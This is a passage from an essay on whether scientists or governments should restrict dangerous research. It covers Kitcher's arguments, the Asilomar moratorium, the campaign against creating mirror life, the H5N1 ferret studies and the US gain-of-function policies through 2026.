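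Mercer is more convincing about the harm that discouragement does. He describes Canadian academics who lost courses, posts or journal space because of their views, and he argues that everyone else takes each case as a warning to avoid the subject. He reports that Kitcher found the arguments for active discouragement and for bans strong but could not decide about them. In the 2001 book, though, Kitcher opposes both, so he and Mercer largely agree on this point.

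Mercer also thinks that conscientious researchers should not leave a field unless everyone else does, because that would leave it to people who care less about the harm. Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, finds a similar objection in the work of Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin. Kitcher replied to them in 2007 that sometimes nobody else would take up the abandoned research, and that in other cases conscientious researchers could limit the damage by criticising the bad work that remained.

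Eigi would rather improve criticism than limit research. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, she argues that a community produces knowledge only to the extent that it has public places for criticism, responds to it, judges it by shared standards and treats its members as intellectual equals. If a field ignores its critics, other scientists are entitled to deny that its results are knowledge. She also wants researchers to be more diverse so that they notice different things. When women entered primatology, which had concentrated on aggression between males, they began studying a wider range of behaviour. Eigi's approach addresses the bias in Kitcher's conditions without stopping anyone's work, but it is slow, and people may suffer in the meantime.

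### From group differences to catastrophe

Kourany reasoned from dangerous viruses to social research. Reasoning in the other direction means asking whether Kitcher's premises still apply when the harm comes from something scientists have built. A virus that spreads easily will infect people whatever they believe about it. The epistemic conditions are therefore unnecessary, since the blueprint for a pandemic is dangerous because it is correct, whether or not the public overrates the evidence for it. Eigi's remedy does not help here either. Critics from many backgrounds can expose a bad theory of racial difference, but finding the errors in a protocol for assembling a virus would make the protocol work better.

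Kitcher's main objection to bans does not apply here either. If a government outlawed experiments that make influenza more contagious, some people might suspect a cover-up, but their suspicion would not make the virus more contagious. Victor thinks that Mill's principle about harm to others might justify limits on research into H5N1, a bird flu with a reported death rate of 60% in people. She points out that scientists who study it can foresee a global crisis even if they do not intend one. Still, answering one objection to a ban is not enough to justify it. Officials may misjudge the risk, and a law that names a dangerous technique may draw attention to it. Even if virologists have a very strong duty to refrain from such research, letting the state enforce that duty requires a separate argument.

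Solar geoengineering is a mixed case. Some critics fear what the technology might do to the climate. Others fear that the mere prospect of cooling the planet will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Kitcher's epistemic conditions still matter for this second harm, because it would come from what people believe. A critic would need to show that politicians are likely to overrate preliminary results, and should also consider whether a ban would convince them that the technology works.

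The duty to refrain is stronger when the harm can't be undone. Eigi reports Kitcher's observation that Mill took a long view and expected the harm done by false doctrines to be temporary. People can recover from a bad theory, even if it takes a century and many suffer in the meantime, but they can't recover from extinction. Kitcher's reply about abandoned fields is also weaker here, because if careful virologists leave and reckless ones stay, the careful ones can't undo an outbreak by publishing a critique. This gives them a reason to persuade their colleagues to stop too, and perhaps a reason to stay if they could make the work safer.

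The argument is also weaker when research could benefit the people it endangers. Kitcher could ignore benefits because, on his account, the disadvantaged had nothing to gain, but pathogen research may lead to vaccines that protect them. If *B* is the number of lives the research can be expected to save, *q* the probability that it causes a catastrophe and *L* the number of lives the catastrophe would take, the expected effect is *B* − *qL*, which may be positive. For example, a project with a one in 10,000 chance of killing ten million people can be expected to kill 1,000, so on this crude calculation it would have to save more than 1,000. Only benefits that safer research could not provide should count. Kourany quotes the biologist Jan van Aken, who made this point about the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. He argued that one more strain added little because researchers already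 had hundreds to compare.

Kitcher's concern for the worst-off doesn't carry over directly either, because a catastrophe could kill anyone, including the researchers. Lack of consent can partly replace it as a reason to limit research. A volunteer in a drug trial can refuse, but people who live near a laboratory usually get no such choice, and people on other continents may not know it exists. Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, since it would rule out almost any activity that puts strangers at risk, including driving. But a scientist who imposes a risk on people she cannot ask should at least be able to justify it to them, and her curiosity or career would not be enough.

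Kitcher's requirement that the harm be clear remains hard to satisfy. For research on group differences, he could point to a long record of failed theories and their effects, but no laboratory has yet caused a civilisation-ending catastrophe. The exploding dinner would be a clear case, but DEEP VZN was not. Kitcher gave free inquiry the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable when scientists can correct a mistake later but much less so when the mistake could be permanent. A duty to refrain may therefore apply to research whose danger is well short of certain.

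## The case for restraint by researchers themselves

A virologist who refuses to do a dangerous experiment may achieve nothing, because another laboratory can do it instead. Some people conclude that the scientists in a field should decide together whether to stop. Those scientists are likely to notice a hazard before any official does, and they can describe the dangerous experiments precisely enough that harmless ones can continue. They may also be more willing to keep a promise they helped write than to obey a rule imposed by a ministry. People who hold this view don't all reject legislation, but they want the profession to act first.

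### Fission and recombinant DNA

Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had reported splitting the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that if fission released extra neutrons, they might split more atoms and start a chain reaction, which could possibly be used in a bomb. He asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish what they learned about the neutrons, so that Germany would not find out. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris went ahead and reported in *Nature* that spring that fission released extra neutrons. The Americans then saw no point in holding back and published too.

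Szilard had more success in 1940, once the war had begun. He persuaded Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor, and American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which could ask authors to delay publication. German physicists later got a discouraging result from impure graphite and relied on heavy water instead, though it is disputed how much this held them back. But Szilard wanted the research to continue and was urging the American government to support it, so his campaign is a precedent for withholding results more than for giving up a line of research.

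The recombinant DNA moratorium did stop experiments. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The halt lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. As ORF Middle East notes, their guidelines influenced the NIH's own rules. The NIH issued these in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

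James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but came to regret it. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes his complaint that colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Watson seems to have been right that most of the experiments were safe, but nobody could be sure of that in 1974, and the pause delayed laboratories by only a few months.

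### One laboratory is enough

Szilard's first attempt failed because one team refused. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether the step would be good. Even if they all mean well, someone is too likely to take it, because the most optimistic of them can act without the others.

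Suppose ten laboratories could carry out the same harmful project. Each assesses it honestly but has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With fifty laboratories, it would be about 92%. Real mistakes are not fully independent, since scientists read the same journals and share many assumptions. If all the laboratories always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 5%. In an actual field, it is probably somewhere between 5% and the figure for independent mistakes.

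Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that a well-meaning scientist should compare evidence with the others who could act, and give weight to the group's judgement if they still disagree, rather than act only on her own best estimate. If the ten laboratories relied on individual care alone, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.5% to bring the combined risk down to 5%. Voting is much more effective. If the project goes ahead only when at least six of the ten judge it safe, the chance of a mistake is about three in a million, although this figure depends even more heavily than the first on the laboratories' errors being independent.

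The same arithmetic counts against giving everyone a veto. Suppose the project is safe and valuable, and any of the ten laboratories can stop it by objecting. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%. A defender of the veto can answer that wrongly blocking a project is less bad than wrongly allowing one, since scientists can start a project later but may be unable to recall an escaped organism. This is a good reason to let one objector delay a project that might do irreversible harm while others examine her evidence. It is a much weaker reason to let her stop the project permanently, particularly if patients would die without the results.

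### How the makers of mirror cells changed their minds

Mirror life is the clearest recent case of scientists turning against their own goal. Life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components, and a mirror bacterium would reverse this handedness, or chirality, throughout. In 1992 scientists writing in *Science* warned that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", and advised anyone planning to synthesise it to consider this before starting. Smith (2025) quoted the line about immunity in *Opening remarks* to a US National Academies workshop.

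For a long time the warning had little effect. When *WIRED* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team led by Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs. In the project's abstract, which Grantome reproduces, the researchers said they would "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The team also promised to assess the risks and rewards of mirror life, and *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* (Dillon) describes plans for a bioethics panel led by a sociologist. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that public funders in China and Europe also supported work in this direction.

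The biochemist Kate Adamala, who was on the American team, thought that anyone who could make a mirror cell would really understand every step needed to make life. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs partly because the body has difficulty detecting them or breaking them down. Around 2024 she and her colleagues realised that such qualities could make a mirror organism disastrous. She told Zadeh that nobody had ordered her to stop and that the change was "very gradual".

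Part of the push came from outside the field. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested looking into the risks. In 2019 the foundation began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, the critic of virus hunting, including work on mirror life.

In December 2024 Adamala, Esvelt, Church and 35 others published their warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The group included four of the five scientists named in the university's announcement of the 2019 grant. Most of them had begun as sceptics.

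Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that lets immune cells display fragments of an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might multiply. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, which might therefore persist in soil and water, living on nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues don't predict that this would happen, but they could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also rejected engineered safeguards, because evolution or human error could defeat them and anyone who had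 a mirror bacterium with safeguards could remove them fairly easily.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said that funders should refuse to support attempts, and that nobody should produce a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes and thought most research on synthetic cells should continue. They also asked governments to consider new laws, so they were not relying on self-restraint alone.

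By April 2025, Zadeh reports, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call to prevent the creation of mirror life. Contributors to Think Global Health wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating it had stopped. This is an achievement for persuasion, but the scientists gave up fairly little. The budget period listed for the 2019 grant had ended in August 2023, and they could still study mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. Their goal was also distant, which made it easier to abandon than an experiment that was about to work.

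### What official bodies recommended

Official bodies have mostly accepted the scientists' distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. On 22 January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a roundtable of twelve people, two of whom had co-written the *Science* article. According to the Government Office for Science's notes, *Mirror life* (2025), the participants wanted funders, researchers, governments and civil society to draw up guidelines that would prevent replicating mirror organisms. They opposed a halt to all mirror research. A limit on the length of mirror DNA, for example, could prevent a full genome while still letting scientists make the short strands useful in medicine.

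Roundtable participants were less sure of the danger than the *Science* authors. The mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from immune cells might also make it worse at causing disease, and nobody knows which effect would be greater. Participants thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, although treating an entire ecosystem would be impossible.

The World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed the same distinction in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026), saying that mirror molecules were not a focus of concern but that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. It proposed no ban of its own and advised governments to use WHO's existing framework for overseeing dual-use research. WHO also thought that mirror life would bring few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because advances in chemistry could supply enough mirror molecules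 for medicine. The British participants had been less confident, noting that chemists can't yet make some promising molecules in quantity and that this is a key motive for wanting mirror bacteria as factories. If they are right, abstaining would mean giving up more than WHO suggests.

*Mirror Life*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief for the Secretary-General that BBC Science Focus dates to March 2026, proposed a global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring before mirror life becomes feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

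Scientists met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 to share knowledge and develop recommendations for governance. The National University of Singapore co-hosted the meeting. In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times, writers from the university argued that scrutiny should increase as research gets closer to a self-replicating mirror organism. They acknowledged that scientists still had no consensus on how far before that point to draw a red line.

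### The case against stopping so early

The most prominent dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. Zhu (2025), writing in *Nature*, agreed that nobody should create organisms that could endanger human health or the environment, but thought it premature to halt basic research because of that risk. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. At the time, nobody knew how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living things. Zhu would treat the first such cell as a checkpoint. Making a mirror cell would be much harder, so there would still be time to write rules, and scientists would by then know more about what they should cover.

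This plan works only if the gap between the first ordinary synthetic cell and the first mirror cell is long enough, and Zhu doesn't estimate how long it will be. The Straits Times article describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell that researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026. They assembled it from non-living components, and it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell isn't alive in the usual sense, so it probably doesn't count as Zhu's checkpoint. Still, it suggests that the checkpoint could come fairly soon, and negotiating an international agreement may take years.

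Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger. He told Zadeh that mirror bacteria would face fierce competition from natural organisms and could not use the same food. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the *Science* article, also expects them to grow slowly, but thinks they would still multiply faster than they died. If mirror bacteria divide at rate *b* and die at rate *d*, their numbers change in proportion to *e*^((*b*−*d*)*t*) over time *t*. Ellington's point about food is a reason to expect a low *b*, and Oehm's point about missing predators is a reason to expect a low *d*. They disagree about which would be lower, and if *b* were even slightly higher than *d*, the population would eventually become large.

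Other critics worry more about priorities and timing. Alexander Titus, who serves on a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that mirror life distracts from real, measurable threats. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes the biochemist Sven Klussmann, who thinks the risks are worth considering but says "we should not restrict research too early".

Researchers could settle some of this without making a mirror organism. Zhu points out that bacteria also carry glycans, complex carbohydrates whose handedness varies more than that of proteins, so the immune system might notice a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that immune evasion should not be hard to test with a laboratory and some funding. His centre has listed experiments that would not advance the creation of mirror life. It seems odd for either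 side to resist doing these experiments first.

### Whether mirror ribosomes cross the line

A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads RNA and assembles proteins. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from succeeding. A mirror ribosome could speed up the search for drugs by producing mirror peptides in large numbers, but it might also make parts for a mirror cell. John Glass, another author of the *Science* article, told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the usual estimate that mirror life is ten to thirty years away.

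A mirror ribosome falls outside the explicit limits that Adamala and colleagues set, because it is neither a genome nor a full set of proteins, although they asked for regular reviews as the science progressed. WHO says only that "for some scientists" the mirror ribosome is a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but he could accept its use in cell-free manufacturing if nobody put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. Zhu says his version would make only peptides and small proteins, up to about 300 amino acids long, and would lack the enzymes that supply a natural ribosome with its raw materials.

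Scientists therefore have no general agreement that covers mirror ribosomes. Self-restraint is also harder here than with mirror bacteria, because a laboratory would have to abandon a decade of ongoing work. Under Bostrom's principle, Zhu should weigh other scientists' fears as well as his own confidence. But the group's judgement is hard to determine. People choose whether to sign a warning, so counting signatures is a poor substitute for asking every laboratory that could build a mirror ribosome. Zhu and more than a dozen other investigators are also writing their own voluntary limits, which would apply to dangerous molecules and organisms of either handedness. If two groups of scientists adopt different limits, an ambitious laboratory can choose the looser ones.

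As a sensible compromise, the laboratories involved could agree now on what to do if one of them succeeds, including whether to publish the full method. Once the method is public, Fady's condition would depend on everyone who can follow it behaving well.

### Judging their own work

Scientists get grants, papers and reputations from the research they are judging. Zhu, the leading opponent of early restrictions, would lose more from a ban on mirror ribosomes than almost anyone. At Asilomar, many of those who set the terms for resuming recombinant DNA experiments wanted to do the experiments. This doesn't show that any of them judged badly, but other industries usually have outsiders inspect their factories.

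The best reply to this criticism is the example of Adamala and her former teammates, who understood the science and had wanted to build a mirror cell, but argued against it. We have more reason to believe people who argue against their own interests than people who warn about somebody else's work. Their example shows that scientists can overcome their interests, but it would be rash to assume that they usually do.

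People who raise alarms have interests too. Zadeh reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the organisation that investigated mirror life and helped to publicise the danger. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that holds discussions about emerging science, raised the issue at a WHO panel. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) recounts that public agencies paid for the early research, while much of the recent campaign came from philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. A foundation's motives can't make an argument about immune cells wrong, and the *Science* paper invited experts to look for mistakes in its argument. But funding does affect which risks get a 299-page report.

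The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to bring in people who have nothing to gain from either answer. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough for mirror life. After she and her colleagues took them through scenarios of how it could fail, many no longer thought existing controls were sufficient. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, wants research funders and journals to enforce a halt, since scientists depend on both for their careers. This would keep much of the decision within science while making it harder for one laboratory to break the halt. But it wouldn't stop someone with private money who didn't want to publish.

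### People outside the field

Zadeh reports that the 2024 warning attracted little public attention, although WHO notes that the effects of mirror life could fall disproportionately on low- and middle-income countries. Even at a synthetic biology competition he attended in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a session on mirror life said in a poll that they had heard of it only briefly or not at all. If the scientists at a few meetings make the decision, nearly everyone it affects will have had no say in it.

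One reply is that researchers need less permission to stop than to carry on. A scientist who declines to make a mirror bacterium imposes no new risk on anybody, so she doesn't have to consult everyone else first. People who might have benefited from the work lose something and could fairly ask her for an explanation, but they have no general right to make her do a particular experiment.

This reply doesn't cover a decision to resume research. Declaring a risk acceptable exposes everyone to it, and at Asilomar mainly molecular biologists made that decision. The organisers had also kept ethical questions and biological weapons largely off the agenda. Lay people can't be expected to assess an experiment on immune cells, but they can say how much risk they would accept for a cheaper drug, and molecular biologists have no special expertise in that. Scientists should therefore not decide alone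 when to end a halt, even if they began it alone.

The organisers of the mirror life debate have tried to include more people. The Carnegie Endowment has convened a policy working group whose co-chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and a former member of parliament who was shadow minister of health. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) mentions plans for meetings with Africa's national science academies. These steps are useful, but experts who consult others can still ignore what they hear.

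At the GESDA event, someone in the audience asked how other countries could enforce the red lines if only twelve countries could afford the research and those twelve agreed on the lines. Two of the speakers answered that countries had kept to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, because they all benefited from it. That is encouraging, but the Protocol is a treaty between governments, and it restricts trade with countries that stay out. A farmer in a thirteenth country would have no comparable protection if a laboratory broke a promise that scientists had made only to one another.

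## The case for decision by public authority

A government can protect the farmer in ways that an agreement among scientists can't. It can inspect laboratories, attach conditions to grants, punish people who break the rules and bargain with other governments. Supporters of public authority also think public bodies have a better right to make decisions about dangerous research. We wouldn't let a company building a dam decide on its own how much flood risk to impose on the valley below, however good its engineers were. A virologist whose experiment could start a pandemic is in a similar position. Nobody can ask each person at risk for permission, so the decision should go to a body that acts for all of them and must answer for its decisions.

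The molecular biologist Alina Chan argued along these lines in the New York Times in August 2026. According to *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, in the campaigning newsletter The Defender, she called for a binding standard set and enforced independently of both the scientists who do the research and the agencies that fund it. This would rule out self-regulation by scientists as well as the usual American arrangement, in which the agency that funds an experiment decides whether it is safe enough.

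### Why voluntary restraint fails

Evans and colleagues defend government control of dual-use research in exceptional cases, including control over what scientists publish. They oppose a position that American scientific bodies took in the 2000s. In 2004 the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, accepted that there was a case for censoring some results but preferred that scientists govern themselves. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity agreed that regulators should not override scientists and publishers.

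As with the smallpox recipe, this leaves the decision to people who need to publish and may never have seen the relevant intelligence. Publishers also have an interest, since they profit from the papers.

The problem became public in 2011, when two teams made strains of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Ordinary H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2016 it had killed 52% of the 854 people with recorded infections. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that a pandemic with a similar death rate could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. The upper figure would require about three billion infections. The teams' strains were less deadly, at least to ferrets.

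In November 2011 the biosecurity board recommended that the papers, then under review at *Science* and *Nature*, omit key details of the methods. It reversed its recommendation in March 2012, after the teams had revised the papers and argued further for their value to public health. The reversal may have been right, but the board could only advise, so the teams and editors could have published the methods even if it had not changed its mind.

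Between the board's two decisions, three leaders of the NIH, including its director, published a newspaper article called *A flu risk worth taking*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, complains that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis beforehand and that the article silenced other virologists. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research, and his claim that the article silenced others is hard to verify. Even so, the leaders of the agency that coordinated the board had taken a public position before the dispute was settled.

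### The trouble with adding up costs and benefits

Taking the decision away from scientists means giving it to officials, who may abuse it. The simplest rule for officials would be to restrict research whenever its expected harm *H* exceeds its expected benefit *B*. As Evans et al. argued in their discussion of danger as a pretext, officials have reasons to overestimate *H* and underestimate *B*. If an official doubles the harm and halves the benefit, she will restrict research whenever 2*H* > *B*/2, or equivalently *B* < 4*H*. She would therefore stop a project expected to do three times as much good as harm.

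Better estimates would not fully solve this, because the rule also doesn't limit what counts as harm. In 2003 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on the causes and consequences of climate change. An official who sincerely believed that cutting emissions would ruin the economy could have counted that ruin as a harm of publishing the data.

Evans and colleagues consider barring regulators from censoring research until they produce compelling evidence that it is dangerous. They think this would only postpone the chilling effect. A scientist starting a five-year project would know that the evidence might turn up in the fourth year, and she might still choose a safer project.

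### Safeguards from free speech theory

Politicians have an incentive to suppress dissent, so liberal states let independent courts strike down laws that restrict speech too much. Evans and colleagues want a similar separation of powers for research. The regulator should be independent of agencies that face short-term electoral pressure, and its staff should have as little reason as possible to exaggerate danger. The biosecurity board didn't meet this standard, since the NIH could choose and dismiss its members.

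A regulator whom the law protects from elections can still be held to account, even though voters can't easily remove it. A legislature can define the regulator's powers in public, require it to publish its reasons and let researchers challenge its decisions in court. Many countries treat judges and central bankers roughly this way, and the arrangement would suit a regulator whose mistakes may take decades to show.

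American constitutional law offers another safeguard. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to a law that restricts speech because of its content. They uphold the law only if it serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest and uses the least restrictive means. They are more lenient towards rules about the time, place or manner of speech. Evans and colleagues similarly propose that regulators of research meet a higher standard when their measures are more intrusive, and they distinguish suppressing information from withdrawing funds. A temporary restriction may also be easier to justify than a permanent one. The scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence were waiting for an antitoxin, whereas nobody could say when the ferret methods would become safe to publish.

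Their last safeguard limits the reasons a regulator may give. It comes from the theory behind Scanlon's example of the bomb instructions, a theory he published in 1972 and later modified. Under it, a restriction is acceptable if people who want fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably refuse to live under a system that allowed it. A ban on bomb instructions passes this test because it leaves people free to judge political questions for themselves, while a ban on revolutionary writing fails because the government would be deciding which opinions they were fit to hear. A regulator may therefore cite the danger of a pandemic, but not embarrassment to the government's climate policy.

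Someone still has to decide which refusals are reasonable under Scanlon's test. Evans and colleagues reply that everyone in the dual-use debate already rejects indiscriminate killing, so the test adds no controversy. This reply works well for bioterrorism, but it is less helpful when people agree that a pandemic would be terrible and disagree about whether an experiment makes one appreciably more likely. The test can exclude bad reasons for a restriction, but a regulator can't use it to determine how large a risk has to be to justify one.

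Restrictions may also fail in practice, because a determined scientist can publish online and a rival in another country may publish first. Evans and colleagues answer that feasibility is a matter of degree, and that even an imperfect restriction is worth having if the information could help someone kill billions of people. They suggest moving the most dangerous research to agencies that can classify it, or confining it to a few laboratories. Richard Ebright, the critic of virus hunting, told Congress in 2014 that the United States should reduce its roughly 1,500 high-containment laboratories to between 25 and 50. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Some historians blame the classification of nuclear research for holding back civilian nuclear power, since only firms large enough to get security clearances could use the results.

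### Seven sets of instructions

After the ferret dispute, the US government issued a 2012 policy under which agencies that could not otherwise reduce a project's risks could ask the scientists to leave out details voluntarily or could classify the research. Classification was hard in practice because an older presidential directive protected "fundamental research" from it as far as possible, a category that covered most biology in ordinary laboratories. A companion policy for universities and other institutions followed in 2014.

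Later in 2014 the government paused public funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, while it reviewed their risks and benefits. By then officials were worried about accidents as well as misuse. In 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that some research should not be done at all, because the danger of a release outweighed anything scientists might learn. Under the guidance that came out of the review in 2017, agencies were again to request voluntary redaction, and to classify research where they already had the authority. Evans and colleagues thought policymakers still had little principled guidance on when they could justifiably censor research.

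In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules with a single framework, set out in *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that this framework left agencies such as the NIH to decide which experiments needed the tougher scrutiny, and that the Trump administration suspended it in January 2025, before it took effect.

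In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, ended funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China, and directed the health department to suspend the rest until a permanent policy was ready. According to the University of Maine's *research compliance* page, the NIH said it would terminate support for such research by foreign entities in those countries, or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend all its other support for such research. Scientists then waited more than fourteen months for the permanent policy.

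Counting that policy, American virologists have had seven sets of federal instructions in fourteen years, and none was an act of Congress. So far, each administration has been able to rewrite the last one's rules, although people who favour public authority usually expect it to be more stable than a promise among scientists.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work with a biological agent that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

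- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

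The ferret studies would fall under this ban, and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus probably would too. The tests that Esvelt opposed probably would not, because finding out whether a natural virus infects human cells does not alter the virus. The rules on foreign research might still apply to a virus-hunting programme. They forbid federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern and require a risk assessment before agencies support potentially threatening work in other countries with inadequate oversight.

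Agencies may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes but does not meet the definition of the prohibited kind. Research falls into this category only if relevant experts see the outcome as a "non-trivial" possibility, so a remote theoretical chance doesn't count. The researcher must plan changes to the experiment and other safeguards to keep it from becoming prohibited research. A single national body, which the policy calls an independent third-party review body, then checks whether the plan is adequate and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. In a declared emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, agency heads can request a review that takes no more than 30 days.

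Researchers and their institutions do much of the work. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether her project is prohibited or potentially so, and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her institution certifies the application. If her project may fall into either category, she must also analyse its risks and benefits with an institutional committee of at least five experts. Each year, the national body may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project falls into neither category.

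A scientist who discovers partway through that her work may be prohibited must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that commit violations can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties apply to deliberate lies and also to failing to recognise and report a dangerous result that nobody had anticipated. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a wrong certification could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

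Purely computational research is exempt, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. By Esvelt's reasoning, this leaves a gap, because a published design could help a terrorist before any honest scientist had made the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presented this as the main news in the policy.

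Under a footnote, creating mirror organisms counts as making a biological agent more harmful. Nobody has made one yet, so the government has taken the unusual step of refusing to fund a dangerous technology before it exists. The footnote doesn't mention mirror molecules, and the scientists who warned about mirror life didn't want to restrict work on those either.

### The deadlines

The policy gave funding agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions must have their own committees and officials in place by 16 January 2027.

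There is no public sign that the agencies met either of the first two deadlines. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy under future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) published a digest on 17 November that describes the policy but no guidance. An agency may have acted without publicity, though guidance that institutions can't find would be of little use to them.

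The delay matters because research that NIH flagged as potentially dangerous under the 2025 order remains paused until the new guidance and review body exist, according to the agency's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees. The new body might approve some of this research, but it doesn't exist yet. For the scientists doing that work, the government has put the restriction into effect more than a year before the procedure that is supposed to make it fair.

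### What microbiologists object to

The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's categories are so broad that shutting down the research in them would make the country less able to deal with infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, also argued that ending the funding would weaken the country's main defence. But Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, thought the policy reduced risk while still supporting science.

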